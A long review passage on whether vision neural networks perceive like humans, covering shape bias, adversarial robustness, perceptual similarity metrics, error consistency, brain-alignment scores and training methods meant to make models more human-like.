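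Networks may have information about shape that they don't use in their answers. Cutler and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a ViT to name shapes in the shaded images. Its accuracy on these images rose from 62% to 97.7%, so the earlier layers must already have carried enough information to tell these shapes apart. But the network saw the same 100 objects in training and testing, so it may have learned to recognise those particular objects. The result doesn't show that it could name the shape of a new elephant or mug.

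Broken outlines also test arrangement, because a viewer has to join separate line fragments into a single contour. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks don't join contours as people do, but can learn to with further training. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised bananas, shovels and other everyday objects in highly fragmented pictures. Cutler and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of training data is a major factor in how well networks do this.

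Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues published a broader comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, and some showed only a patch of texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small objects, which preserved internal detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

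This could be consistent with the near-human scores on anagrams, because the pieces of an anagram contain painted detail, such as an eye or part of a trunk, which silhouettes lack. A network could be good at combining detailed parts and still be poor at recognising an object from its outline. Silhouettes are also further from ordinary photographs, so the concern about unfamiliar images applies to them too.

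### Is convolution to blame?

One explanation for these failures is the convolutional architecture. Its early layers combine only nearby pixels, so local patterns might dominate from the start. BagNets show that this can happen, since they classify many photographs correctly using only small patches of each image. The best models on the anagram test were also all attention-based, and DINOv2 needed its long-range connections to do well.

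However, other comparisons show that training matters at least as much as architecture. In the shuffling experiment, the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 27.6% of its accuracy with basic training and 61.8% with modern training, close to the result for the attention-based ViT. The convolutional ConvNeXtV2 did slightly better than that ViT. In the anagram test, two attention-based networks of the same design scored 23.6% and 77.8% after different training.

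Attention also doesn't guarantee a preference for shape. In the experiment by Cutler and colleagues, the least texture-biased network was a ViT, and the most texture-biased was Swin, which also uses attention. Swin compares patches only within a limited window, so the difference could come from how far information can travel within a layer. But the ViT had also trained on about 300 times as many images, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

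Architecture probably still plays some part. Burgert and colleagues found that EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvMixer, all convolutional, remained heavily dependent on local shape despite modern training. The contour results suggest how to reconcile these findings. If convolutional networks can learn to join line fragments when their training requires it, convolution doesn't prevent them from acquiring the skill. Ordinary training on photographs does little to encourage it, because local parts are usually enough to identify the object.

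### Texture in the brain

Networks predict human brain activity well, which is surprising if people recognise objects by their overall form and networks by local patterns. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) proposes that the brain also has texture-like representations, and that these are what the networks match. Its argument starts from the observation that networks that recognise objects more accurately don't reliably predict brain responses better.

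Loke (2024) reports related evidence from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The study used texture synthesis to generate new images that kept the texture statistics of the originals but not their spatial arrangement. A network's responses to these scrambled images predicted the EEG signals as well as its responses to the originals did.

People can easily tell a cat from a scrambled mixture of cat fur and whiskers. If a network's response to the scrambled image predicts the brain's response just as well, the prediction must be missing something that people's answers depend on. The monkey experiments on controlling neurons similarly showed that a model could predict responses to photographs accurately and still be wrong about what drives them. EEG is a coarse measure, though, so the brain may have signals about overall form that don't show up clearly at the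 scalp.

These results also make texture seem less foreign to human vision. The human visual system registers texture as well as shape, and people can name many textures when asked. People and networks differ in how much weight they give each cue when identifying an object, and many networks may give no weight to how the parts are arranged.

### Do shape bias and robustness go together?

A small perturbation can change fine surface detail more easily than an outline, so a network that relies on outlines should be harder to fool. Geirhos and colleagues stated in their paper's subtitle that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. If that were generally true, shape bias and adversarial robustness might both reflect a single, more human way of seeing.

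Adversarial training raises the usual measure of shape bias. Doshi and colleagues found that the bias increased with the perturbation budget used in training. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training increased shape bias on the cue-conflict test more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape did.

The increase largely disappears in tests that don't rely on the ratio. On the separate shapes and textures used by Kim and colleagues, 12 adversarially trained networks showed no significant change in preference and were no better at recognising either cue. On the anagram test, adversarial training had little or no effect at any perturbation budget. Training on stylised pictures also had little or no effect on that test, and in the 3D test it raised ResNet-50's shape bias only from 56% to 58%.

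The likely explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore texture without teaching it anything new about shape. Suppose a network names the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 60%, so its shape bias is 25%. If training cuts its texture answers to 20% and doesn't change its shape answers, its shape bias doubles to 50%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

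There is also little evidence that shape bias causes robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite one study in which training on stylised images may have improved robustness independently of shape bias, and another in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well networks generalise. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and found that robustness to random noise correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62). Sensitivity to whole shapes therefore seems to be the better predictor, but the models also differ in size and training data, which could improve both this sensitivity and robustness. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an adversarial perturbation.

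Research on spatial frequency gives another reason to distinguish robustness from human-like vision. Any image is a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given width. Researchers find out which frequencies matter for recognition by adding noise to one narrow band at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* that people rely on a band about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. The neural networks they tested relied on bands two to four times as wide, so noise at frequencies that people don't use could still disrupt a network.

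Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training made the band even wider, even though it teaches networks to ignore patterns that people overlook. Doshi and colleagues also found that models with wider bands tend to have higher anagram scores, a strong correlation of 0.83. They count the wider band among the human-like qualities of the high scorers, but if the human band is narrow, a wider one is less like human vision. A model can apparently become more robust, or better at recognising whole shapes, while using a less human range of detail.

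These results also help to explain how perturbations from robust networks can make people see a dog as a bird, even though adversarial training does little to improve whole-shape recognition. A beak and some feathers in the right places may be enough to change a person's answer, and a network that is sensitive to the same local parts as people can produce both. The network doesn't need to represent how those parts form a whole bird, because the human viewer can combine them.

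## How is perceptual alignment measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers measure how closely a model's perception matches people's by comparing distances between images, answers about images, or internal responses to them. These scores agree poorly. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 measures on 80 vision models in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Noise explains some of the disagreement, but the measures also test different things that "sharing a concept" can mean.

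### Distances between images

Perturbation budgets measure distance in pixel values, which can be far larger or smaller than the difference people see. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is moved one pixel to the right, every value switches between 0 and 1. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, the ℓ2 distance is then √150,528, or about 388, which is the largest possible, yet the two pictures look the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring changes how a picture looks a great deal but its pixel values only a little. Pixel distance treats every value separately, so it misses how neighbouring values go together, which is what people respond to.

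Zhang and colleagues built a distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) from a network's internal responses. They first collected 484,000 human judgments. In each, a person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original.

To compute LPIPS, one runs both images through a trained network and compares the responses at several stages, five in the version that *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes. Each filter j at stage i produces a map of responses across the picture, a_ij. After normalising these maps, one calculates the following, as set out in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021):

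LPIPS(x, x′) = the sum over all stages i and filters j of w_ij · [the mean squared difference between a_ij(x) and a_ij(x′)]

The weights w_ij can't be negative, and training adjusts them so that the version people chose tends to have the smaller distance. Suppose blurring a picture changes an edge filter by 0.4 and adding noise changes a grain filter by 0.6. With equal weights, the noisy version is further from the original. If people find the blurred version less similar, training might double the weight on the edge filter, making the distances 0.8 for blur and 0.6 for noise.

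Even before this fitting, the network's responses matched human choices better than older formulas did. Networks trained without labels did about as well as classifiers, but networks with random weights did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sense of perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) presents a competitive distance that uses no neural network and no training, only small regression problems solved on the pixels of the images being compared. A system can therefore agree with people about blur and noise without any concept of what the picture shows.

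LPIPS is also of little use for measuring larger differences, because its human judgments were of image patches 64 pixels wide. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to whole images in *DreamSim*. They used image generators to make sets of three pictures that varied in features such as pose, camera angle, colour and number of items, and asked people which of two pictures was more like the third. Existing metrics, which mostly compare colours and textures, often didn't match people's choices. The researchers then adjusted pretrained networks to fit those choices, which made the resulting distance more sensitive to layout and meaning.

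Both metrics test whether a model shares people's similarity judgments. *DreamSim* uses judgments that people make almost automatically and agree on, which makes the data cleaner but leaves out cases where similarity depends on what a person attends to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a red circle, which could be more like a red square or a blue circle.

They also tested whether metrics and people ignore the same differences. People saw an original patch and a distorted one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. A good metric should give the smallest distances to the pairs that people most often mistake for identical.

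### Attacks on image distances

A metric built from an ordinary network is vulnerable to the same attacks as the network. An attacker can follow the gradient to find the perturbation within a budget that most increases the distance from the original, so that two pictures that look the same are far apart on the metric. The attacker can also search for a picture that looks completely different from the original but has almost no distance from it. The model metamers of Feather and colleagues come close to this for any distance based only on a network's late stages, because the search that produced them minimised the difference in internal responses.

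The researchers who introduced LipSim in 2023 showed that such attacks work on DreamSim, and built a distance with a provable limit. LipSim's network, g, satisfies:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

If the distance between two images is ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂, perturbing one image by ε can change the distance by at most ε. Suppose version A is closer to the original than version B by 1 unit. Perturbing the original by less than 0.5 can't reverse that order, because each distance changes by less than 0.5. The constraint on g that guarantees this somewhat reduces agreement with people on unperturbed images. Croce and colleagues (2025) instead trained CLIP's image network adversarially to keep its responses stable. The resulting distances were robust to attacks and also matched human judgments better than those of ordinary CLIP.

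A limit based on pixel distance has the drawback that Tramèr and colleagues described for classifiers. Their change from a goldfinch to a pineapple was no larger in pixel distance than some imperceptible noise. The guarantee above therefore puts the same limit on how much the perceptual distance can rise for either change, although people would want it to rise only for the change to a pineapple.

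### Mistakes on the same images

Two systems can be equally accurate and still find different images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure this. It records whether each observer was right or wrong about each image, and compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

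chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one observer is right on 90% of images and the other on 80%, we would expect both to be right on 72% and both wrong on 2%, for a chance agreement of 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A κ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means they make errors on the same images.

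On cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, was then regarded as the best model of that system, but its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the formula for κ. In the example above, one observer makes twice as many errors as the other, so they can agree on at most 90% of images and κ can't exceed 0.62. If one observer never makes a mistake, κ is 0 however accurate the other is. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, discussed below, also reanalyses human and network answers to outline drawings. Differences in accuracy lowered κ between people and networks. The method of converting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 categories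 made the networks favour the same few answers, which raised κ between networks.

Error consistency is also a noisy measure. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence intervals for 52 models and found that every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. In simulations with 400 images, the interval for a single pair of observers was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap that earlier research had found between people and machines. That gap held when they averaged over all experiments, but many reported differences between models did not. They recommend using at least 1,000 images, with accuracy near 75%.

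Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, showed that a model's alignment score can rise a lot without any change to its weights. When they blurred the test images given to a large CLIP model, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as the human average. People had seen each image for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision loses fine detail at such short exposures, so the blur brought the model's input closer to what people could see.

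Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, which raises the highest error consistency (κ) it could achieve with them. Wolff and colleagues calculated that this maximum peaks at 0.674 on this benchmark, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A system that recognises more of these images than people do will therefore get a low score even if it sees everything people see.

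Error consistency tests whether two systems have the same category boundaries, but only at the tested images, and it ignores which wrong answer each system gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, that counts as agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) adds a measure that avoids this problem by comparing a model's answer for each silhouette with the most common answer from ten people, even when that answer is wrong. On this test, more accurate models did not necessarily agree more with people.

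### Similarity judgments and brain responses

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. To get a model's choice, researchers find the two pictures that produce the most similar internal responses and count the third as the odd one out. For a whale, a shark and a cow, a model might leave out the cow while a person leaves out the shark. The task tests similarity judgments directly, but it usually doesn't specify what kind of similarity matters, so a mismatch may only mean that the person was thinking about biology while the model's responses mostly reflected the background.

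Representational similarity analysis makes a similar comparison without asking anyone for a judgment. For every pair of images, researchers calculate:

dissimilarity = 1 − the correlation between the system's responses to the two images

With 102 images, comparing every pair gives 5,151 numbers for a model and 5,151 for a brain region, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. The score shows whether the two systems treat the same images as similar, but not why. If every bird in the test appears against the sky and every fish in water, a network that responds only to backgrounds could get the same score as one that recognises the animals.

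To compute a brain-prediction score, researchers fit a linear model to predict brain responses from a network's features, then test it on new images. The score tests shared sensitivity in only one direction. If the brain responds differently to two images but the network doesn't, the prediction fails. But the linear model can ignore features that the brain doesn't use, so also responding to patterns that people overlook lowers a network's score little.

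*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that fitting a large number of weights or averaging scores over much of the brain can hide important differences. For example, *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that some trained networks and networks with random weights predicted brain responses about equally well, although they captured different parts of the response.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 47 models and to brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns by filling in missing parts of videos, had the highest overall score on both. But for most brain regions, several very different models scored so close to the best one that the researchers treated them as equivalent. In almost all regions, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as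 well as another person's brain activity did. Linear prediction can therefore no longer show how these models differ from a human brain.

They then added a stricter test. The first visual area in one person's brain can be scored on how closely it resembles each visual area in another person's brain, and these lists of scores are very similar from person to person. A network layer that corresponded to the first visual area should produce the same list, but even top-ranked models often did not. A model can match each area fairly well without reproducing how the areas relate to one another.

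### Which dogs look most like cats?

A label doesn't show how close a decision was. Two systems might both call every dog a dog but disagree about which dogs look most like cats. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared how strongly networks and macaques favored one category over another for each picture. They used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The recordings from each monkey covered 100 neurons from the IT cortex and from V4, an earlier visual area.

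For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they took these steps:

1. Reduce each system's responses to 25 numbers per picture.
2. Find the direction in those 25 dimensions that best separates the two categories. A picture's position along it is its decision variable.
3. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across the pictures of one category, then do the same for the other category.
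4. Divide by the correlation between two halves of the same system's neurons or units, to correct for noise.

The final score is the average over all categories and pairs. Each correlation is computed within a single category, so two systems don't score higher for both distinguishing cars from planes.

| Systems compared | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
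| Monkeys and 43 ordinary ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 robust networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Robust networks therefore share leanings with one another much more than with monkeys. This seems to conflict with Reznik and colleagues' finding that 17 robust networks agreed with one another no more often than with people. But that study's images came from a search for disagreement between robust networks, while the monkeys saw ordinary objects placed in natural scenes. Networks with similar training can lean the same way on typical images and still differ on images for which training gave them no guidance.

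Robust networks score no better than ordinary ones on decision variable correlation, even though they controlled monkey neurons much more reliably in the experiments by Prince and colleagues. Both results can be right, because decision variable correlation tests shared sensitivity to the differences between unaltered pictures and so can miss most of what adversarial training changes. In the earlier example, the neuron responds only to *a* and the model predicts *a* + 5*b*. Removing the 5*b* would greatly improve control but could raise the model's correlation with the neuron on photographs by only 0.001.

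The comparison between monkeys used only two animals and a small sample of their neurons. Qian and colleagues also caution that the objects may not matter to monkeys in the way they do to people.

### Straighter paths through video

Perceptual straightness uses video instead of separate pictures. Each frame produces a response, x_t, in some layer of a network, so a video traces a path through the space of possible responses. Its curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

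v_t = x_t − x_{t−1}, curvature at t = the angle between v_t and v_{t+1}

When a bright dot crosses three pixels, the frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the steps between frames are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between those steps is 120°. A system that recorded only the dot's position would produce 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight path. Earlier experiments found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel values, perhaps because a straight path makes the next frame easier to predict.

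*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured the curvature of the path that video frames trace through the representations of many networks. Ordinary image classifiers made the path more curved than it was in pixel values. Adversarially trained classifiers made it straighter than their ordinary counterparts did, and most also made it straighter than it was in the pixels. Their predictions also changed less from frame to frame.

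Robustness alone doesn't explain this. Networks trained to cope with blur, noise and similar corruptions didn't straighten videos, and neither did a network that gains some adversarial robustness from a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Adversarial training had only a small effect on networks that mark the outline of every object in a frame, probably because their output has to change whenever something moves.

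People and some networks share the property of straightness, but measuring it doesn't directly test any of the four senses of a shared concept. A system that recorded only the position of the largest bright object would produce a straight path whenever that object moved steadily, even though it couldn't tell a dog from a truck.

### How well the measures agree

Ahlert and colleagues found that the average correlation between measures was low, with some surprising patterns. Models' scores on the odd-one-out task, which measures behaviour, correlated more with measures of the first visual area of the cortex than with other behavioural measures. Another measure, which compares the parts of a picture that matter most to a model with the parts people attend to, did not correlate significantly with any of the others.

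This affects public rankings such as Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that averages behavioural and neural scores. At the time of the comparison, its top two models ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores. Behavioural scores varied more between models, so they largely determined the average. When Ahlert and colleagues ranked models on each measure separately and averaged the ranks, the new order correlated only 0.47 with the original.

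Noise probably lowers many of these correlations. If half of the variation in each of two measures is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. Since error consistency often can't distinguish models with similar scores, a low correlation between it and another measure doesn't prove that the two measure different things.

But noise can't easily explain why some measures rise with ImageNet accuracy while others fall. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.53. Qian and colleagues found that decision variable correlation tends to fall as ImageNet accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.70. In the 2020 experiments, error consistency had no clear relationship with ImageNet accuracy for cue-conflict images or line drawings, but it rose with accuracy for silhouettes and fell as accuracy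 rose for ordinary photographs.

One possible reason is that a more accurate network may respond to more patterns, including some that the brain doesn't use, and the measures treat these extra patterns differently. Weights fitted to predict brain responses can leave them out. But these patterns may count heavily in the direction that best separates cars from planes in the network's own responses. A network could therefore contain more of what the brain responds to and still classify objects in a less brain-like way.

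The disagreement also arises partly because studies use different datasets and different ways of reading out a decision. When Qian and colleagues calculated error consistency and decision variable correlation from the same monkey recordings, the two measures gave similar results. Anyone comparing two published alignment scores therefore needs to check the images and the method used to turn a network's responses into answers, as well as the formula.

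### Why a high average doesn't rule out attacks

All of these scores average over images chosen without searching for a model's worst failure. In the linear classifier from the first section, random changes of 2/255 typically shifted the classifier's score by about 0.03, while changes of the same size matched to the weights shifted it by 11.8. If an alignment test added a million random patterns of that size, the largest shift would probably be about five times the typical one, or 0.15. The classifier could therefore pass every trial and still fail on the matched changes.

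More human-like scores on ordinary images don't rule out this possibility. The blurred CLIP model matched the human average for shape bias, but blurring is a fixed calculation, so an attacker can compute the gradient through it and put the perturbation into the coarse patterns that remain. The *a* + 5*b* example shows a similar gap in brain prediction.

Testing how a model handles optimised inputs requires searching for such inputs. Controversial stimuli use a search to test category boundaries, and model metamers use one to test which differences the model ignores. A good result shows only that the search found no failure, unless the model also has a robustness proof like LipSim's.

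## Does more data or different training make models see more like people?

With more training data, models recognise distorted pictures about as well as people do and rely more on shape, but they still mostly get different pictures wrong than people do. As networks become more accurate, the small changes that fool them tend to fall further from the parts of a picture that people consider important. Some changes to training help with these problems, but only some of the researchers who proposed them tested adversarial perturbations, and those tests were fairly weak.

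### More data and larger models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and noisy photographs. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 56% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on about 1.3 million.

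Error consistency, which measures whether two systems fail on the same pictures, improved much less. It was 0.21 between people and ResNet-50 and 0.28 between people and CLIP, the highest score. Noisy Student scored only 0.17. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were still more accurate than the models, such as sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12, where the best models had overtaken people. Part of the reason may be that the error consistency formula limits the score when two systems differ in accuracy.

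*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) took scale much further, with a model trained on about 4 billion images. One version had a shape bias of 87%, then the highest on record, compared with 96% for people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, scored that version (ViT-22B) and some older models on the same 17 sets:

| Model | Training images | Shape bias | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
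|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |

ViT-22B had about 3,000 times as much training data as ResNet-50, and its shape bias was almost nine tenths of the way from ResNet-50's to people's. But its error consistency with people was only 0.05 higher than ResNet-50's. Wolff and colleagues put error consistency between two people at 0.43. Even the 0.05 gain is uncertain, because Geirhos and colleagues found a difference of 0.03 between two ordinary ResNet-50s from different sources.

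Training data can affect a model's errors more than its architecture does. On pictures reduced to edges, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two architectures trained on the same photographs, had an error consistency of 0.68. ResNet-50 and a copy trained on stylised pictures had an error consistency of 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, which would also help explain why perturbations transfer so well between them.

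The study included versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, though it didn't attack any of the models. Shape bias rose steadily with the amount of this training, and error consistency rose from 0.18 to 0.24. However, these networks did worse on ordinary distortions, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

### Where attacks fall as accuracy rises

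In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs, looking for the smallest ℓ2 change that altered each answer. They compared the perturbations with maps of the parts that people consider important. The maps came from ClickMe, a game in which people teach a network to recognise objects by highlighting useful parts, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

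More accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The average correlation between perturbation and map was 0.38 for MixNet-L, which labels 79% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and −0.15 for a giant version of EVA, a transformer with 90% accuracy. EVA's perturbations therefore tended to fall on parts that people hadn't marked.

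The increase in robustness may be smaller than it looks. The attack took only three steps, and a longer search would probably have found smaller perturbations. The giant EVA network also uses images 336 pixels wide instead of the usual 224, so changing every pixel value by the same amount makes the ℓ2 norm 1.5 times as large. But image size can't explain the whole trend, because Linsley and colleagues found nearly the same correlation with the ℓ∞ norm, which doesn't add up changes across pixels.

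The mismatch with the human maps is also hard to interpret, because the maps show only where a perturbation falls. Static on a monkey's face may mean nothing to a person, while a subtle change to its outline may make it look like another animal. The study found that perturbations for attention-based networks matched the maps less well than those for convolutional networks. Yet people responded more to perturbations for attention-based networks in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. A poor match with the maps therefore doesn't show that a perturbation has no effect on people.

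The fit between networks and primate vision has also stopped improving as networks become more accurate. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, used 135 networks to predict recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys. A small ConvNeXt with 74% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet with 85%. In highly accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces, things associated with faces, and other objects. Adversarial training made no difference to the fit.

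In a larger comparison, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that the best fit to IT cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that point, the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, which is more accurate than people on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture, fitted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. The researchers argue that recent networks gain accuracy from cues that people don't rely on, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

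The evidence that the fit has stopped improving is stronger than the evidence that it is getting worse. The 2023 recordings covered only 14 pictures per monkey and came from sites chosen because they responded to faces. The trend lines in the 2025 comparison follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, which may not be typical. Other datasets also give different results. For example, *Alignment between Brains and AI* found that more accurate vision models matched better.

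### Training on the parts people mark

If networks rely on the wrong parts of a picture, one remedy is to penalise them for it during training. The neural harmonizer, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with the ClickMe maps. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, it minimises:

classification loss + λ · [the sum over several scales of the difference between the network's gradient map and the human map]

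The gradient map shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, and λ sets how much weight training gives to matching people. Comparing the maps in both blurred and detailed form rewards the network for relying on roughly the same area as people, even if the details differ. People had marked nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures, and the network learned from the rest in the ordinary way.

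Harmonization improved adversarial robustness in the 283-network study. A harmonized ResNet-50 changed its answer at an average perturbation size of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. In a picture of a monkey, for example, the attack distorted only the face.

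That match follows almost directly from the training, because the harmonizer makes the gradient resemble the ClickMe maps and the attack follows the gradient. Linsley and colleagues then compared the attack with ClickMe maps of new pictures. Changing the gradient can also make an attack fail even when small changes to the picture would still cause the network to answer wrongly. A search that uses only the network's outputs, like the one Reznik and colleagues ran, would be a better test of robustness.

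The monkey recordings are more independent evidence, because the harmonizer doesn't train on them. Harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the other networks in all three sets of recordings. So training on what people mark seems to change more than just the attack pattern, but nobody has tested whether perturbations from harmonized networks change what people see.

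### Classifying with an image generator

Jaini and colleagues tested models that had learned to generate pictures from text, with no training as classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise. To classify a picture x, one adds noise to it and asks the model to restore it once for each class, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the class c that minimises:

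the average, over noise levels t, of w_t · ‖x − x̂(x_t, c)‖²

Here x_t is the noisy picture, x̂ is the model's restoration of it, and w_t is the weight of that noise level. If the picture shows a dog, the model should restore it more accurately with the prompt for "dog" than with the prompt for "clock".

Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%, compared with 92% to 99% for individual people. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest for any model at the time. The generators also responded to some illusions as people do. When Jaini and colleagues gave them a drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, the generators produced a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, depending on the prompt.

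Much of the shape bias may come from the noise, which hides fine texture. Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 with the same kind of noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy fell from 56% to 43%, and its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Imagen also received the pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, as blurring did for CLIP in the study by Wolff and colleagues. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti, which generates images without removing noise, had a shape bias of 92%.

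The tests used distorted pictures and illusions but no adversarial perturbations, so they don't show whether generative classifiers are more robust to such perturbations. An attacker could in principle follow the gradient through the whole restoration process, although this would take far more computation than attacking an ordinary classifier.

### Starting with an infant's eyesight

Newborns' vision is blurry, with little contrast or colour, while networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gradually changed the training pictures based on measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. In their main version, each pass through the training data represented two months of life.

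The pictures became sharper and more colourful as the simulated age increased. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the researchers split each picture into coarse and fine light-dark patterns and deleted the weakest ones. The threshold for deletion fell with age, so later pictures kept more of the faint patterns. The researchers tested every network on normal, sharp pictures.

On a set of 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63%. One version of the developmental training raised the shape bias to 90% but lowered accuracy somewhat. Another raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65%. Contrast mattered most. In a separate comparison, changing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone. Showing the same alterations in random order worked less well than following the order of development.

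The researchers chose their settings partly for high shape bias, but the networks also did better on a different kind of test, *IllusionBench*, in which the parts of a scene form a larger shape, such as an animal. The most shape-biased network identified 36% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger model that was told to look for the shape. This suggests that the training improved recognition of overall form, which a high score on cue-conflict images doesn't guarantee.

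Adversarial robustness improved too. At the strongest setting of a projected gradient descent attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%, although the networks had never trained on adversarial perturbations. Lu and colleagues also report gains against "black-box attacks", but these were random noise, a far weaker test. Adversarially trained networks still did well against gradient-based attacks. The developmental networks handled many ordinary distortions better and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train.

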